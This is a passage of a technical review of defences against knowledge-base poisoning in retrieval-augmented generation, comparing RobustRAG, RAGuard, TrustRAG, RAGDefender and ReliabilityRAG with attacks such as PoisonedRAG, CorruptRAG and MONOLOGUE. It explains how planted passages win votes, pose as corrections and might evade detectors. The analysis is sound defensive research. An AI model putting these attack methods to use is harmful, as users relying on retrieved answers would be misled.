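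*TrustRAG* (2025), which introduced the filtering defence of that name, tested the keyword version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA with three models. Without an attack, accuracy was 54% with each model. At a poisoning rate of 20%, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%, and the attack succeeded on 27% to 50% of questions. Choudhary and colleagues found that isolated HotpotQA passages always produced an abstention, which would suggest even worse results. The models may have done better than that by answering many questions from memory, or from one passage that happened to be enough.

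Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions first. The example would become "Who portrayed Corliss Archer in Kiss and Tell?", followed by "What government position did Shirley Temple hold?" Splitting would also help the search, since Temple's name isn't in the original question. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) found that on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps, an ordinary search retrieved all the necessary passages for only 7% of the three-step questions.

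Xiang and colleagues didn't test the idea. Kumar's experiments come close to testing it, although they involved neither RobustRAG nor an attacker. A small model judged each passage separately, and Kumar measured how often it ranked a useful passage above an irrelevant one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.927 on a benchmark of questions that one passage can answer, but only 0.643 on HotpotQA.

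For the later steps of MuSiQue questions, the score was 0.546 when the model judged passages against the original question and 0.840 when it used the correct simple questions, which the benchmark supplies. When another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the simple questions, the score was 0.637 with the top-ranked passage as input and 0.533 without it, no better than with the original question. Splitting questions can therefore recover much of what is lost by reading passages separately, but the right questions are hard to write in advance because the second often depends on the answer to the first.

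If the model that splits the question reads the top-ranked passage, an attacker can plant that passage and change what the system asks next. A safer design would use RobustRAG's answer to the first question to write the second. The final answer would then be guaranteed only if the answers to both steps were. If each step had the 38% certified accuracy that Mistral achieved on RealtimeQA, and the two were independent, the system could guarantee correct answers to about 14% of two-step questions.

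## When poisoned passages are many: comparisons by RAGuard and RAGDefender

Voting over passages works only if clean answers outnumber poisoned ones. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with nine clean passages and one poisoned one. The standard PoisonedRAG attack is much harsher, because it plants five passages for a question and the system retrieves only five. Later papers tested voting under conditions at least this harsh, usually to show that a new detection method does better.

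### Five planted passages for five places

Cheng and colleagues compared their own detector, RAGuard, with three prevention methods. They used PoisonedRAG to attack 100 questions from each of three benchmarks (N = 5, with a default k of 5), and GPT-3.5 generated the answers. The table shows accuracy under attack for these methods and for two other detectors from the same paper.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
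|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Duplicate filtering | 13.2% | 20.6% | 16.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 17.5% | 29.4% | 23.1% |
| RobustRAG | 63.2% | 57.4% | 53.0% |
| TrustRAG (detector) | 56.2% | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| Simple perplexity filter (detector) | 65.9% | 66.8% | 51.5% |
| RAGuard (detector) | 99.9% | 97.3% | 98.8% |

RAGuard retrieves 3k passages, so 15 here, and applies three tests to each. Two of them use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, in this case the small GPT-2. For a piece of text R with |R| words, the score is

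$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid r_0,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

White-box PoisonedRAG joins a string tuned for the retriever to a fluent false statement, so one part of the passage should be much less probable than the other. RAGuard splits each passage in two and scores how improbable each half is. It removes the passage if the two scores differ by an unusual amount, if either score is unusually high, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. RAGuard judges what is unusual by comparing each passage with 1,000 texts drawn at random from the knowledge base. The model then answers from the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

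The third test can't work quite as the paper describes it. It removes any passage more similar to the question than 97.5% of the random texts are. The top 15 passages out of 2.7 million would nearly always exceed that threshold, poisoned or not, so the test would delete almost everything the search returned. Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard wrongly removed only 3% of clean passages on Natural Questions, so they presumably ran something different.

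Accuracy is also surprisingly high. With RAGuard and no attack, GPT-3.5 answered every Natural Questions target correctly, while Zou and colleagues got 70% with PaLM 2 on what should be the same 100 questions. The ranking of the defences is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Where RobustRAG's correct answers came from

Cheng and colleagues don't give a separate number of retrieved passages (k) for RobustRAG. If it retrieved five in this test, almost none would have been clean, since poisoned passages filled 96% of the places on Natural Questions and all of them on HotpotQA in Zou and colleagues' experiments. If it retrieved its usual ten, at most five would have been clean, which is not a majority. Clean passages winning a vote therefore can't explain most of the 53–63% accuracy.

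The correct answers more likely came from the model's own memory. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, every defence used k = 5, and black-box PoisonedRAG filled almost all five retrieved places on HotpotQA. RobustRAG still answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 13% for the undefended system. Because the retrieved passages supported the wrong answer, the model must have known or guessed the right one.

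RobustRAG gives the model two chances to use what it knows. The model may reject a false claim when it reads one passage alone, without four others that agree with it. It may also reject the claim at the final prompt, which contains only keywords instead of the persuasive text. Reading passages separately seems to matter. Two other defences in the benchmark, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, also tell the model to draw on its own knowledge, but they put all the passages in one prompt. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 57–58% of the time against them and 31% of the time against RobustRAG.

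This benefit is unrelated to RobustRAG's guarantee, and it would mostly disappear for questions the model can't answer from memory, such as those about recent news or a company's internal files.

The gain from duplicate filtering is harder to explain, since Zou and colleagues found that removing exact duplicates changed neither attack success nor the share of poisoned passages retrieved. Deleting repeated clean texts wouldn't help, because the poisoned passages already ranked above them. The filter must have removed some poisoned passages, which could happen if the language model that wrote them sometimes produced the same text twice. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many texts the filter removed.

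### Whether detection explains the difference

Cheng and colleagues say the prevention methods scored low because they don't identify and remove poisoned passages, which therefore continue to affect the answers. This explanation fits paraphrasing and duplicate filtering well. But if detection mattered most, TrustRAG should have beaten RobustRAG on every dataset, and it scored seven points lower on Natural Questions.

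TrustRAG's problem was that it flagged too many clean passages, which left the model with too little useful text to read. On Natural Questions it missed only 6% of the poisoned passages but flagged 55% of the clean ones. On HotpotQA it missed fewer poisoned passages than RAGuard did (1.6% against 5.9%), but it flagged 69% of the clean ones, compared with RAGuard's 10%, and its accuracy was 22 points lower.

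RAGuard also starts with more passages. When Cheng and colleagues had it retrieve more before filtering, the share of poisoned passages it caught barely changed, but accuracy rose and then levelled off. Some of its lead over RobustRAG may therefore come from retrieving more passages. A fairer test would have let RobustRAG vote over 15 passages too, ten of them clean.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for RAGuard. Let q be the probability that a retrieved passage is poisoned and gets past the filters. If q is below one half, the theorem puts accuracy at

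$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1-e^{-ck}, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-q\right)^2 q$$

This guarantee is very weak. The value of c is at most 1/162, when q is 1/6, so with k = 5 the guaranteed accuracy is never more than 3%. For a perfect filter, with q = 0, it is zero. The proof also assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its passages are clean, but Zou and colleagues found that one poisoned passage among five succeeded 48% of the time. RAGuard's high scores are experimental, and no proof comparable to RobustRAG's supports them.

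Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on RAGuard, got a different ranking on Natural Questions. These are their results for black-box PoisonedRAG, with accuracy first and attack success second:

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% / 62% | 6% / 81% | 13% / 81% |
| Paraphrasing | 25% / 62% | 14% / 73% | 16% / 79% |
| RobustRAG | 43% / 31% | 57% / 31% | 40% / 36% |
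| TrustRAG | 68% / 5% | 77% / 7% | 60% / 6% |

TrustRAG is well ahead on all three benchmarks here, but its accuracy hardly depends on what the knowledge base contains. When Zhang and colleagues added five passages with the correct answer for each HotpotQA question, accuracy rose from 13% to 64% for the undefended system and from 40% to 72% for RobustRAG. TrustRAG's accuracy fell from 60% to 57%.

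Judging by the researchers' logs, this happened because TrustRAG's first stage often deleted all the retrieved passages, even when every one was clean. Its second stage asks the model to combine its own knowledge with whatever is left, so the model then had to answer from memory. That works against poisoning if the model knows the answer, but it defeats the purpose of retrieval. The loss of accuracy is clearest under the Phantom attack, whose passages never reached the model in this benchmark. Under this attack, the undefended system answered 97% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, RobustRAG 85% and TrustRAG 59%.

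### Four poisoned passages for every clean one

In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) tested defences when most of the passages were poisoned. For each Natural Questions query, they used five clean passages, one containing the answer and four irrelevant, then added poisoned passages in multiples of five. With 20 poisoned passages and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the answering model, the attack succeeded 89% of the time without a defence. RobustRAG reduced this to 69%, and the researchers' own detector, RAGDefender, reduced it to 2%.

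Voting can't work here because only one clean passage contains the correct answer, while the attacker has up to 20 votes. Two poisoned passages would have been enough to win. RobustRAG's keyword version does no better, because a name that appears in one answer out of 20 falls below its threshold. With GPT-4o in place of Gemini, RobustRAG still got 18% of the questions right, probably from memory again.

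No other way of counting passages would fix this. Suppose 20 passages name Mount Fuji and five name Mount Everest. A rule that picks Everest because it has less support would pick Fuji if the numbers were reversed. To do better, a defence has to use some other difference between true and false passages.

RAGDefender uses the fact that planted passages tend to resemble each other, since they all make a similar claim about the same question. On MS MARCO, the average cosine similarity was 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between clean ones. For questions that one passage can answer, the method works as follows:

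1. It sorts the passages into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings.
2. It picks out the five most distinctive words in the retrieved passages and counts how many passages contain at least three of them. If more than half do, it treats the larger group as poisoned, and otherwise the smaller one. The size of that group is its estimate of k′.
3. It lists the most similar pairs of passages, taking as many pairs as a group of that size would contain. Each passage gets a score that adds up the squared similarities of its pairs.
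4. It deletes the passages with the highest scores, up to the estimated number.

In the paper's example, which uses three distinctive words instead of five, the question is which city is the capital of France. Four planted passages name Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse and Nice, and one clean passage is about Paris. The planted passages share words such as "capital" and "France" and form the larger group, so the estimate is four. The six most similar pairs all come from these four passages, and deleting the four leaves only the passage about Paris.

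None of this requires calling a language model. RAGDefender took about 0.8 seconds per question, compared with an average of 9.6 for RobustRAG. RAGDefender also works better when the attacker plants more passages, because a bigger cluster is easier to find. Averaged over six models on Natural Questions, the attack success rate against RAGDefender fell from 10% with equal numbers of poisoned and clean passages to 5% with six times as many poisoned passages as clean ones.

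### When honest passages resemble each other

The second step may fail when most passages are honest. Suppose nine honest passages name Everest as the highest mountain and one planted passage names Fuji. The honest passages share most of the distinctive words and form the larger group, so RAGDefender would probably delete all nine and keep the false one, whereas plain voting would choose Everest.

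Kim and colleagues' experiments on Natural Questions wouldn't have shown the problem, because each question had only one clean passage with the answer and the other four were irrelevant. Without an attack, Gemini's accuracy fell by 2% and the other models' accuracy didn't change, but those tests used the same kind of passages.

RAGDefender also seems to delete a fair amount of clean text in its own tests. When 20 of 25 passages were poisoned, it estimated 21.4 on average and caught 94% of the poisoned ones, or about 19. That implies it deleted two or three of the five clean passages. It usually kept the clean passage needed for the answer, since GPT-4o answered 73% of the questions correctly.

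An attacker who knows about the method could try to make the planted passages less alike. Kim and colleagues tested this on MS MARCO with twice as many poisoned passages as clean ones. The table shows the attack success rates. The third defence listed, Discern-and-Answer, trains a separate model to recognise conflicting passages.

| Attacker's method | RobustRAG | Discern-and-Answer | RAGDefender |
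|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 73% | 41% | 12% |
| Changing sentence structure | 79% | 38% | 8% |
| Mixed strategy | 80% | 45% | 13% |

When the attacker directly minimised the similarity between the planted passages, the attack succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% without a defence. Kim and colleagues think the defence is hard to evade because poisoned passages must keep the question's key terms to stay relevant. Planting several groups of passages with different false answers didn't help the attacker much either. With ten times as many poisoned passages as clean ones, that attack succeeded 18% of the time on Natural Questions.

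All of these attackers tried to hide the cluster, and none tried to make honest passages look like a cluster, for example by planting slightly altered copies of a true article. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

The 2% figure also depends on the rest of the system. In BlendedRAG, which combines keyword search with embedding search, RAGDefender reduced average attack success over three benchmarks only from 90% to 62%. This test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and six poisoned passages for every clean one. The defence worked much better in two other designs, REPLUG and Self-RAG, where the averages were 19% and 13%. With a hundred poisoned passages for every clean one, it failed even in the basic system, where attack success on HotpotQA was 82%.

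### Retrieving more passages

The simplest way to restore a clean majority is to retrieve more passages. If an attacker has planted five passages and the system retrieves 50, at least 45 are clean. This didn't protect a system with no other defense in Zou and colleagues' tests, where PoisonedRAG still succeeded 41–43% of the time on HotpotQA at k = 50. Voting over the same passages should work better, but only if enough of the clean ones contain the answer.

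Cheng and colleagues found that most questions had no more than five relevant clean texts in the knowledge base. Suppose 50 passages are retrieved. If five clean passages give the right answer, five poisoned ones give the attacker's answer and the other 40 produce abstentions, the vote is tied. Retrieving another 50 would add only more abstentions. The same shortage affects RAGuard, whose accuracy began to fall when the attacker planted more than seven passages per question.

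Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying k, the number of retrieved passages, on Natural Questions. Most attacks on the undefended system stayed highly effective regardless of k because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant.

A large majority of clean passages can therefore give less protection than it appears to. Choudhary and colleagues tested RobustRAG's keyword version with nine clean passages and one false text in the style of PoisonedRAG. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 1% of the time when the clean passages came from Google Search and 10% of the time when they came from a Wikipedia collection. Google probably returned more passages that stated the answer.

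On HotpotQA, again with Wikipedia, the attack succeeded 25% of the time, which Choudhary and colleagues attribute to questions that need more than one passage. If the model abstains on all nine clean passages, the only vote comes from the attacker's passage, and the keywords of the false answer pass RobustRAG's threshold.

Adding good passages to the knowledge base works better than retrieving more of what is already there. After Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages per question, RobustRAG answered 71% of the targeted MS MARCO questions correctly, against 34% for the undefended system. The benefit of voting was smaller on HotpotQA (72% against 64%) and Natural Questions (69% against 65%). However, the researchers wrote these passages specifically for the questions under attack and began each passage with the question. An operator could do something similar for common questions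 by adding an FAQ page, but not for every question a user might ask.

The number of passages an attacker must plant to form a majority depends on how many honest passages there are. If a company's refund policy appears in only one document, two planted passages are enough. Papers on both detection and voting often argue that attackers won't plant large numbers of passages, because doing so costs money and an operator might notice. That is reasonable for a well-known fact on the open web, but less so for the refund policy.

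### Filtering before the vote

Detection and voting can be combined. A filter can first remove some poisoned passages, which makes it easier for the clean ones to win the vote. Choudhary and colleagues tested this combination with the Attention-Variance Filter, which checks for passages that have too much influence on the answer.

The filter uses attention weights, numbers inside a language model that roughly indicate how much each word of the answer draws on each word of the prompt. It adds up the weights for each passage and converts each sum to a percentage of the total. If the variance of these percentages is above a threshold (26.2 in the experiments), the filter removes the passage with the largest share and checks again. It stops when the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the defender expects to be poisoned.

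If one poisoned passage receives 28% of the attention and nine clean ones receive 8% each, the variance is 36 and the filter removes the poisoned passage. If five poisoned passages receive 14% each and five clean ones receive 6% each, the variance is only 16 and the filter removes nothing, although each poisoned passage receives more than twice as much attention as a clean one. Like a vote, the filter works only when the poisoned passages are a minority. On multiple-choice questions with four poisoned passages out of ten, the attack succeeded about a third of the time.

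The main experiments used one poisoned passage out of ten. RobustRAG's keyword version kept attack success at 7% or less in all 30 combinations of model, benchmark and attack. But in 17 of them it answered fewer questions correctly than the filter did, which Choudhary and colleagues attribute to how much content RobustRAG discards.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting. Five of the 17 cases involve multiple-choice questions, for which Xiang and colleagues use a plain vote over the options instead of keywords. Their plain vote guaranteed 71% accuracy with Mistral on such questions, while the keyword version reached only 55–57% in Choudhary and colleagues' tests.

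The combined defence applied the filter, then counted keywords in the answers from the remaining passages. Its attack success rate averaged 1.2% and was lower than that of keyword voting alone in all 18 cases. Its accuracy was one to six points higher in 14 cases and the same in the other four.

Adding the vote to the filter reduced attack success in 11 of the 12 short-answer cases, but accuracy rose in five and fell in five. The vote mostly stopped attacks that got past the filter and did not give the system many more correct answers.

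## When a single poisoned passage is enough

In a 2026 test on Natural Questions, a single planted passage defeated a RobustRAG-style vote on 43% of the targeted questions, even though with k = 5 the other four retrieved passages were clean and should have outvoted it. This is probably because many clean passages contain no answer and so add nothing to the vote.

### Presenting the false answer as an update

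PoisonedRAG's passages only assert a false answer, so the attack works best when they fill most of the top k results. A single poisoned passage has to outweigh the clean ones in the same prompt, and recent attacks do this by mentioning the true answer. If the poisoned passage states that the true answer used to be correct, clean passages that give that answer look out of date and no longer contradict the poisoned one.

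CorruptRAG works this way. With one planted passage and GPT-4o as the answering model, its two variants succeeded on 85% and 89% of Natural Questions targets, against 52% for PoisonedRAG. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also tested whether more evidence for the true answer would help, by adding five correct passages per question to the knowledge base and retrieving ten passages instead of five. PoisonedRAG's success fell to between 1% and 17% on the three benchmarks, but CorruptRAG still succeeded on 72–81% of questions. The correct passages probably outnumbered the false one by about five to one, yet the model usually gave the false answer. The paper doesn't test voting in this setting, but it should work well, since five or so correct answers would outvote one.

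Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, make the update more elaborate, with invented events that supposedly changed the answer and institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. Their attack succeeded on 61–91% of questions, depending on the benchmark and on which of four small open models gave the answers. But the collections were tiny. For Natural Questions, they indexed at most 127 clean passages for 100 questions, so there was little evidence for the true answer. They leave tests of RobustRAG and other defences to future work.

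MONOLOGUE, an attack presented by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, provides the most useful evidence on defences. Its passages present the true answer as the earlier record and then report a correction. One test question asked how many episodes are in season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire*. The planted passage gave the true number, 23, as the initial listing and claimed that later studio records confirmed 24. The model repeated both numbers and answered 24.

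Zhao and colleagues used 100 questions from each benchmark, with k = 5 and Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model. A second language model judged whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer, which is more reliable than string matching when responses tend to mention both answers. Without a defence, MONOLOGUE succeeded on 82% of questions from Natural Questions, 82% from HotpotQA and 40% from MS MARCO. Much of this success comes from the update story, as a version that only asserted the false answer succeeded on 55% of questions from Natural Questions.

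### Rewriting the retrieved passages

One of the defences in the MONOLOGUE paper, called "Paraphrase", uses a language model to rewrite each passage after the search has returned it. Zou and colleagues used the same name for rewording the question, which this defence leaves unchanged. Rewriting the passages comes too late to keep a planted one out of the top k, so it can help only by making that passage less persuasive.

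The table compares this defence with the vote. Each cell shows the attack success rate with no defence, then with rewritten passages, then with the vote. AuthChain uses passages that cite institutional authority, and the prompt injection attack inserts a command to the model.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONOLOGUE | 82% / 63% / 43% | 82% / 77% / 39% | 40% / 39% / 20% |
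| CorruptRAG-AK | 65% / 58% / 48% | 49% / 47% / 34% | 60% / 49% / 29% |
| AuthChain | 58% / 60% / 41% | 63% / 59% / 32% | 33% / 35% / 21% |
| Prompt injection | 49% / 45% / 33% | 56% / 47% / 35% | 48% / 15% / 12% |
| PoisonedRAG | 34% / 37% / 25% | 33% / 38% / 27% | 14% / 16% / 18% |

Rewriting the passages lowered MONOLOGUE's score by 19 points on Natural Questions, but by only five on HotpotQA and one on MS MARCO. With 100 questions per benchmark, the two smaller drops could easily be due to chance. PoisonedRAG did slightly better after the rewriting.

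This is roughly as expected, because a good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning, including any false claims. The *Chicago Fire* passage might become "Early listings gave 23 episodes, but the total was later corrected to 24." Every phrase has changed, but the passage still gives the answer as 24. To leave out the false claim, the rewriting model would have to classify it as probably false, which would make the defence a form of detection. A looser rewrite might lose the claim by accident, but it would also lose facts from the clean passages.

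Rewriting should work better when an attack depends on its form. The largest drop in the table is for prompt injection on MS MARCO, from 48% to 15%, perhaps because a model that rewrites a command often turns it into a description or drops it. On the other two benchmarks, the figure for the same attack fell by only four and nine points.

### A vote with one poisoned passage in five

Voting over passages did better. In a supplementary test, Zhao and colleagues ran the same planted passages through a defence that answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This defence roughly halved MONOLOGUE's success on all three benchmarks.

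It also removed most of MONOLOGUE's advantage over other attacks. Without a defence, success on Natural Questions ranged from 34% for PoisonedRAG to 82% for MONOLOGUE. With the vote, it ranged from 25% to 48%, and CorruptRAG-AK had the highest rate. I think an update story works mainly by discrediting the other passages in the prompt. When the model reads the planted passage alone, there is nothing to discredit, and the passage gets one vote like any other. PoisonedRAG's passages don't discredit the clean ones, so isolating them weakens the attack less.

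Zhao and colleagues don't give any thresholds or the rule for combining answers in this test, so it isn't clear how closely the defence follows either version of RobustRAG. They also don't report accuracy, and some of the prevented attacks may have ended in refusals. The defended and undefended runs used the same judge, so the comparison is reasonable, although a note on the results mentions revised counts without explaining the revision.

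### How abstentions shrink the majority

The paper shows that one poisoned passage among five is often enough to defeat the vote. It doesn't report the individual votes, so it doesn't show how this happens. The most plausible explanation is that many of the clean passages contribute no vote.

A retrieved passage can be on topic without containing the answer. An article about the cast of *Chicago Fire* may rank high for the question about episodes without answering it. In the CorruptRAG paper, GPT-4o-mini checked the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries, and most queries had fewer than three relevant passages, even without an attack. On HotpotQA, a single passage often isn't enough to answer the question.

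Suppose a user asks for the highest mountain and the system retrieves five passages, one of them poisoned. The model answers "Fuji" from the poisoned passage, "Everest" from one clean passage, and "I don't know" from the other three. If the program ignores abstentions, as RobustRAG's keyword version does, the vote is tied one to one even though four of the five passages are clean.

The outcome of a plain vote then depends on how the program breaks ties. If it favours the answer from the higher-ranked passage, the attacker will usually win, because MONOLOGUE's passages ranked between 1.0 and 1.4 on average.

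The keyword version doesn't resolve the tie either. Only two answers are not abstentions, so with α = 0.2 and β = 3 the threshold is

$$\mu = \min(0.2 \times 2,\ 3) = 0.4$$

Both names have a count of 1, so both pass. The final prompt lists "Everest" and "Fuji" without their counts, and the model has to pick one from memory.

Raising α doesn't help here because both names have the same count, so no threshold can separate them. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 1 and both names still pass. Any higher threshold removes both.

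The next table extends the example to other numbers of useful clean passages. One of the five passages is always poisoned, each name counts as a single keyword, and the useful passages are all assumed to produce "Everest".

| Clean passages that produce "Everest" | Plain vote, ignoring abstentions | Keywords in the final prompt, α = 0.2 | Keywords in the final prompt, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fuji | Fuji | Fuji |
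| 1 | tie | Everest, Fuji | Everest, Fuji |
| 2 | Everest | Everest, Fuji | Everest, Fuji |
| 3 | Everest | Everest, Fuji | Everest |
| 4 | Everest | Everest, Fuji | Everest |

A plain vote needs two useful clean passages to beat one poisoned passage. The keyword version needs three to remove the false name at α = 0.3, and at α = 0.2 it can't remove the name even if all four clean passages agree.

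A defender could count abstentions as votes. "I don't know" would then win the original example by three to one to one, and the attack would fail. But even without an attack, the system would answer "I don't know" whenever most retrieved passages were irrelevant, which is common on Natural Questions. It would leave unanswered many questions that an ordinary system gets right from a single good passage.

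### Why this doesn't contradict RobustRAG's guarantee

RobustRAG certifies questions individually, and only when the clean passages support the answer strongly enough. In the example above, the correct answer leads by one vote among the clean passages. A plain vote is certain only if that lead is greater than k′, which is also one, so the proof fails and a correct answer isn't guaranteed.

With k = 5 and one poisoned passage, only four passages are clean. At α = 0.2, the keyword version needs more than four useful clean answers for a proof, so it can't certify any question, however good the search results are. At α = 0.3 it needs three, which matches the table. Even with ten passages per question, Xiang and colleagues could certify at most 38% of short-answer questions, so an attack could succeed on many of the others without violating any certificate.

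They acknowledge this limit. They argue that when the useful clean passages don't outnumber the poisoned ones, even a person relying only on those passages couldn't answer accurately.

A real counterexample would be a question with a valid certificate that the system got wrong with no more than k′ poisoned passages. Zhao and colleagues didn't compute certificates, so their test couldn't have produced a counterexample. MONOLOGUE questions the target system before attacking it, but this doesn't affect the proof, which already allows for an attacker who knows everything about the system.

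The results show how much the measured protection depends on the search. In Xiang and colleagues' own tests, attacks on short-answer questions succeeded at most 15% of the time, with nine clean passages from Google for every poisoned one. The MONOLOGUE test used four clean passages from a fixed collection.

### Passage isolation against SilentRetrieval

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tests a voting defence against an attack that adapts a relevant passage to the retriever and adds a false claim in the same style, so that the text reads almost like an ordinary passage. The defence generates an answer from each retrieved passage separately, groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85, and returns the answer with the most support.

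Qian tested it on 3,452 Natural Questions queries with one poisoned passage each and Llama 2 7B as the answering model. The vote reduced attack success from 57.5% to 38.2% with five retrieved passages and to 31.4% with ten. Ten passages worked better even though the planted passage reached the top ten more often than the top five (85% of queries against 77%). The extra clean passages seem to have added enough correct votes to make up for that. This fits the explanation based on abstentions but doesn't confirm it, since Qian doesn't say how the vote treats abstentions.

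The attack may not have caused all of the remaining successes. GPT-4, which judged the responses, still classed 21.3% of them as endorsing the attacker's answer when Qian left the false claim out of the planted passages. The raw figures may therefore understate how much of the attack's effect the vote stopped.

Grouping by similarity solves one of RobustRAG's problems, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" can count as the same answer, but it could create another. The embeddings of "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" are probably very close, and a program that puts them in one group would add the true answer's votes to the false one's. An attacker who can choose the false answer could pick one that differs from the true answer by a single digit. Qian doesn't test this attack.

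Changes to the search can also help a vote by keeping the planted passage out of the results. Qian combined embedding search with keyword search and reranked the results with a model that reads the question and each passage together. The planted passage reached the top five for 55% of queries, down from 77%. With the vote added, attack success fell to 25.6% for five passages and 21.3% for ten. In a test without the vote, an attacker who tuned passages against the same reranker recovered a few points.

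Both tests of voting used small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B, so they are weak evidence about current frontier models. A single false passage can still mislead newer models. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests without a defence, GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's answer 46% of the time. A stronger model might improve a vote because it can answer more questions from its training, and so can reject a false claim even when it reads that claim alone. But it might also be better at recognising when a passage doesn't answer the question, and so abstain more often, which would leave fewer clean votes against the poisoned one.

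## ReliabilityRAG: keeping the largest set of passages that agree

RobustRAG writes its answers from a list of keywords or from summed token probabilities, and it gives the tenth search result as much weight as the first. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) criticize both choices. Three of the six also worked on RobustRAG.

ReliabilityRAG argues that RobustRAG has two weaknesses. First, counting keywords or tokens loses too much information, which lowers accuracy even without an attack and harms long answers most. Second, RobustRAG ignores the search engine's ranking. Search companies have spent more than two decades fighting websites that try to manipulate their rankings, so the first result should be harder to poison than the tenth.

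ReliabilityRAG still has the model answer from each passage separately. But it uses those answers only to decide which passages to keep, and then gives the model the full text of the kept passages in a single prompt.

### Drawing the contradictions

The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and the program drops any passage that produces "I don't know".
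2. A natural language inference model, a small model trained to judge how two statements relate, estimates for every pair of answers the probability that they contradict each other.
3. The program draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between two passages if that probability is at least 0.5.
4. It finds the largest set of passages with no line between any two of them. If several sets tie, it compares them from the top rank down and takes the one with the higher-ranked passages.
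5. The model answers the question from all the passages in that set together.

Mathematicians call the set in step 4 a maximum independent set. The program finds it by checking every subset, which takes milliseconds for up to 20 passages (about a million subsets).

The paper's example has five passages, two of them poisoned. Suppose these are passages 4 and 5. The graph has two largest sets without contradictions, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. Both begin with passages 1 and 2, so the program chooses between 3 and 5 and keeps {1, 2, 3}.

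The tie exists only because the inference model found no contradiction between passage 5 and passages 1 and 2. The tie-break then excluded the poisoned passage because it ranked below the honest one. The poisoned passage would have been kept if it had ranked third and the honest one fifth, or if passage 3 had produced "I don't know", which would have left {1, 2, 5} as the only largest set.

### What the guarantee requires

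A perfect inference model finds no contradictions among the k − k′ honest passages, so they form a valid set. A valid set that contains a poisoned passage can't contain any honest ones, so it has at most k′ members. If fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the honest set is the largest, and the program keeps exactly the honest passages.

Real inference models make mistakes. Let h = k − k′ be the number of honest passages, ε₁ the probability that the model reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the probability that it misses one between an honest and a poisoned answer. Shen and colleagues require k′ to be at most k/5, and

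$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{a}{h}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-a)h-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,h}$$

for some constants a (between 0 and ½) and δ (between 0 and 1), where e is about 2.718. Under these conditions, the probability that a poisoned passage gets into the largest set shrinks exponentially as k grows.

With 20 passages, four of them poisoned, and a = ¼, the inference model must report false contradictions for fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs and miss at most about a quarter of real contradictions. The model that Shen and colleagues use is right 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on an adversarial one. Those scores don't translate directly into ε₁ and ε₂, because the tests also include pairs that agree or are unrelated, but they don't suggest that the model easily meets the limits. The limit on ε₁ also tightens as h grows, so a longer list of passages needs a more accurate inference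 model.

The theorem holds only when k is "large enough", and 20 is small for this purpose. One term in the proof bounds the chance that false contradictions break up the honest set, and in this example it equals

$$e^{-a(h-1)/6} = e^{-0.625} \approx 54\%$$

So the proof guarantees little for lists short enough to search completely. But in simulations with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%, the chance of including a poisoned passage stayed near zero with up to about 3 poisoned passages out of 10, or 7 out of 20.

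The proof and the simulations treat errors on different pairs as independent, which seems doubtful for short answers. If eight honest passages all produce "Mount Everest", the inference model compares the poisoned answer with the same words eight times and gives the same result each time. With a miss rate of 25%, the model would miss all eight contradictions about once in 65,000 questions if the errors were independent, but one time in four when the answers are identical.

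The theorem also assumes that every honest passage is relevant. In the Google results that Shen and colleagues collected, only 19–31% of passages contained the correct answer, depending on the benchmark. Ten results would then include two or three useful passages, too few for a limit of one fifth to allow even one poisoned passage.

RobustRAG's certificate covers a specific question and holds whatever the attacker writes, whereas ReliabilityRAG guarantees only a probability that no poisoned passage reaches the final prompt. That probability depends on how often the inference model errs on text the attacker may have written to fool it. Because the guarantee doesn't extend to the final answer, it doesn't produce a certified accuracy.

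### Sampling from a long list

Fifty passages have about 10¹⁵ subsets, too many to check, so ReliabilityRAG draws small samples from long lists. In the experiments it drew 20 pairs from 50 passages, choosing each passage with a probability proportional to 0.9^(rank − 1), which favors higher-ranked passages. The model answered from each pair, and the program built the contradiction graph from those 20 answers.

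These weights give the top passage about a 10% chance in each draw, the 25th 0.8% and the 50th 0.06%. Over all 40 draws, a poisoned passage has a 99% chance of appearing at least once if it ranks first, 28% if it ranks 25th and 2% if it ranks 50th. Much of the protection against poisoned low-ranked passages therefore comes from rarely reading any low-ranked passages, including useful ones.

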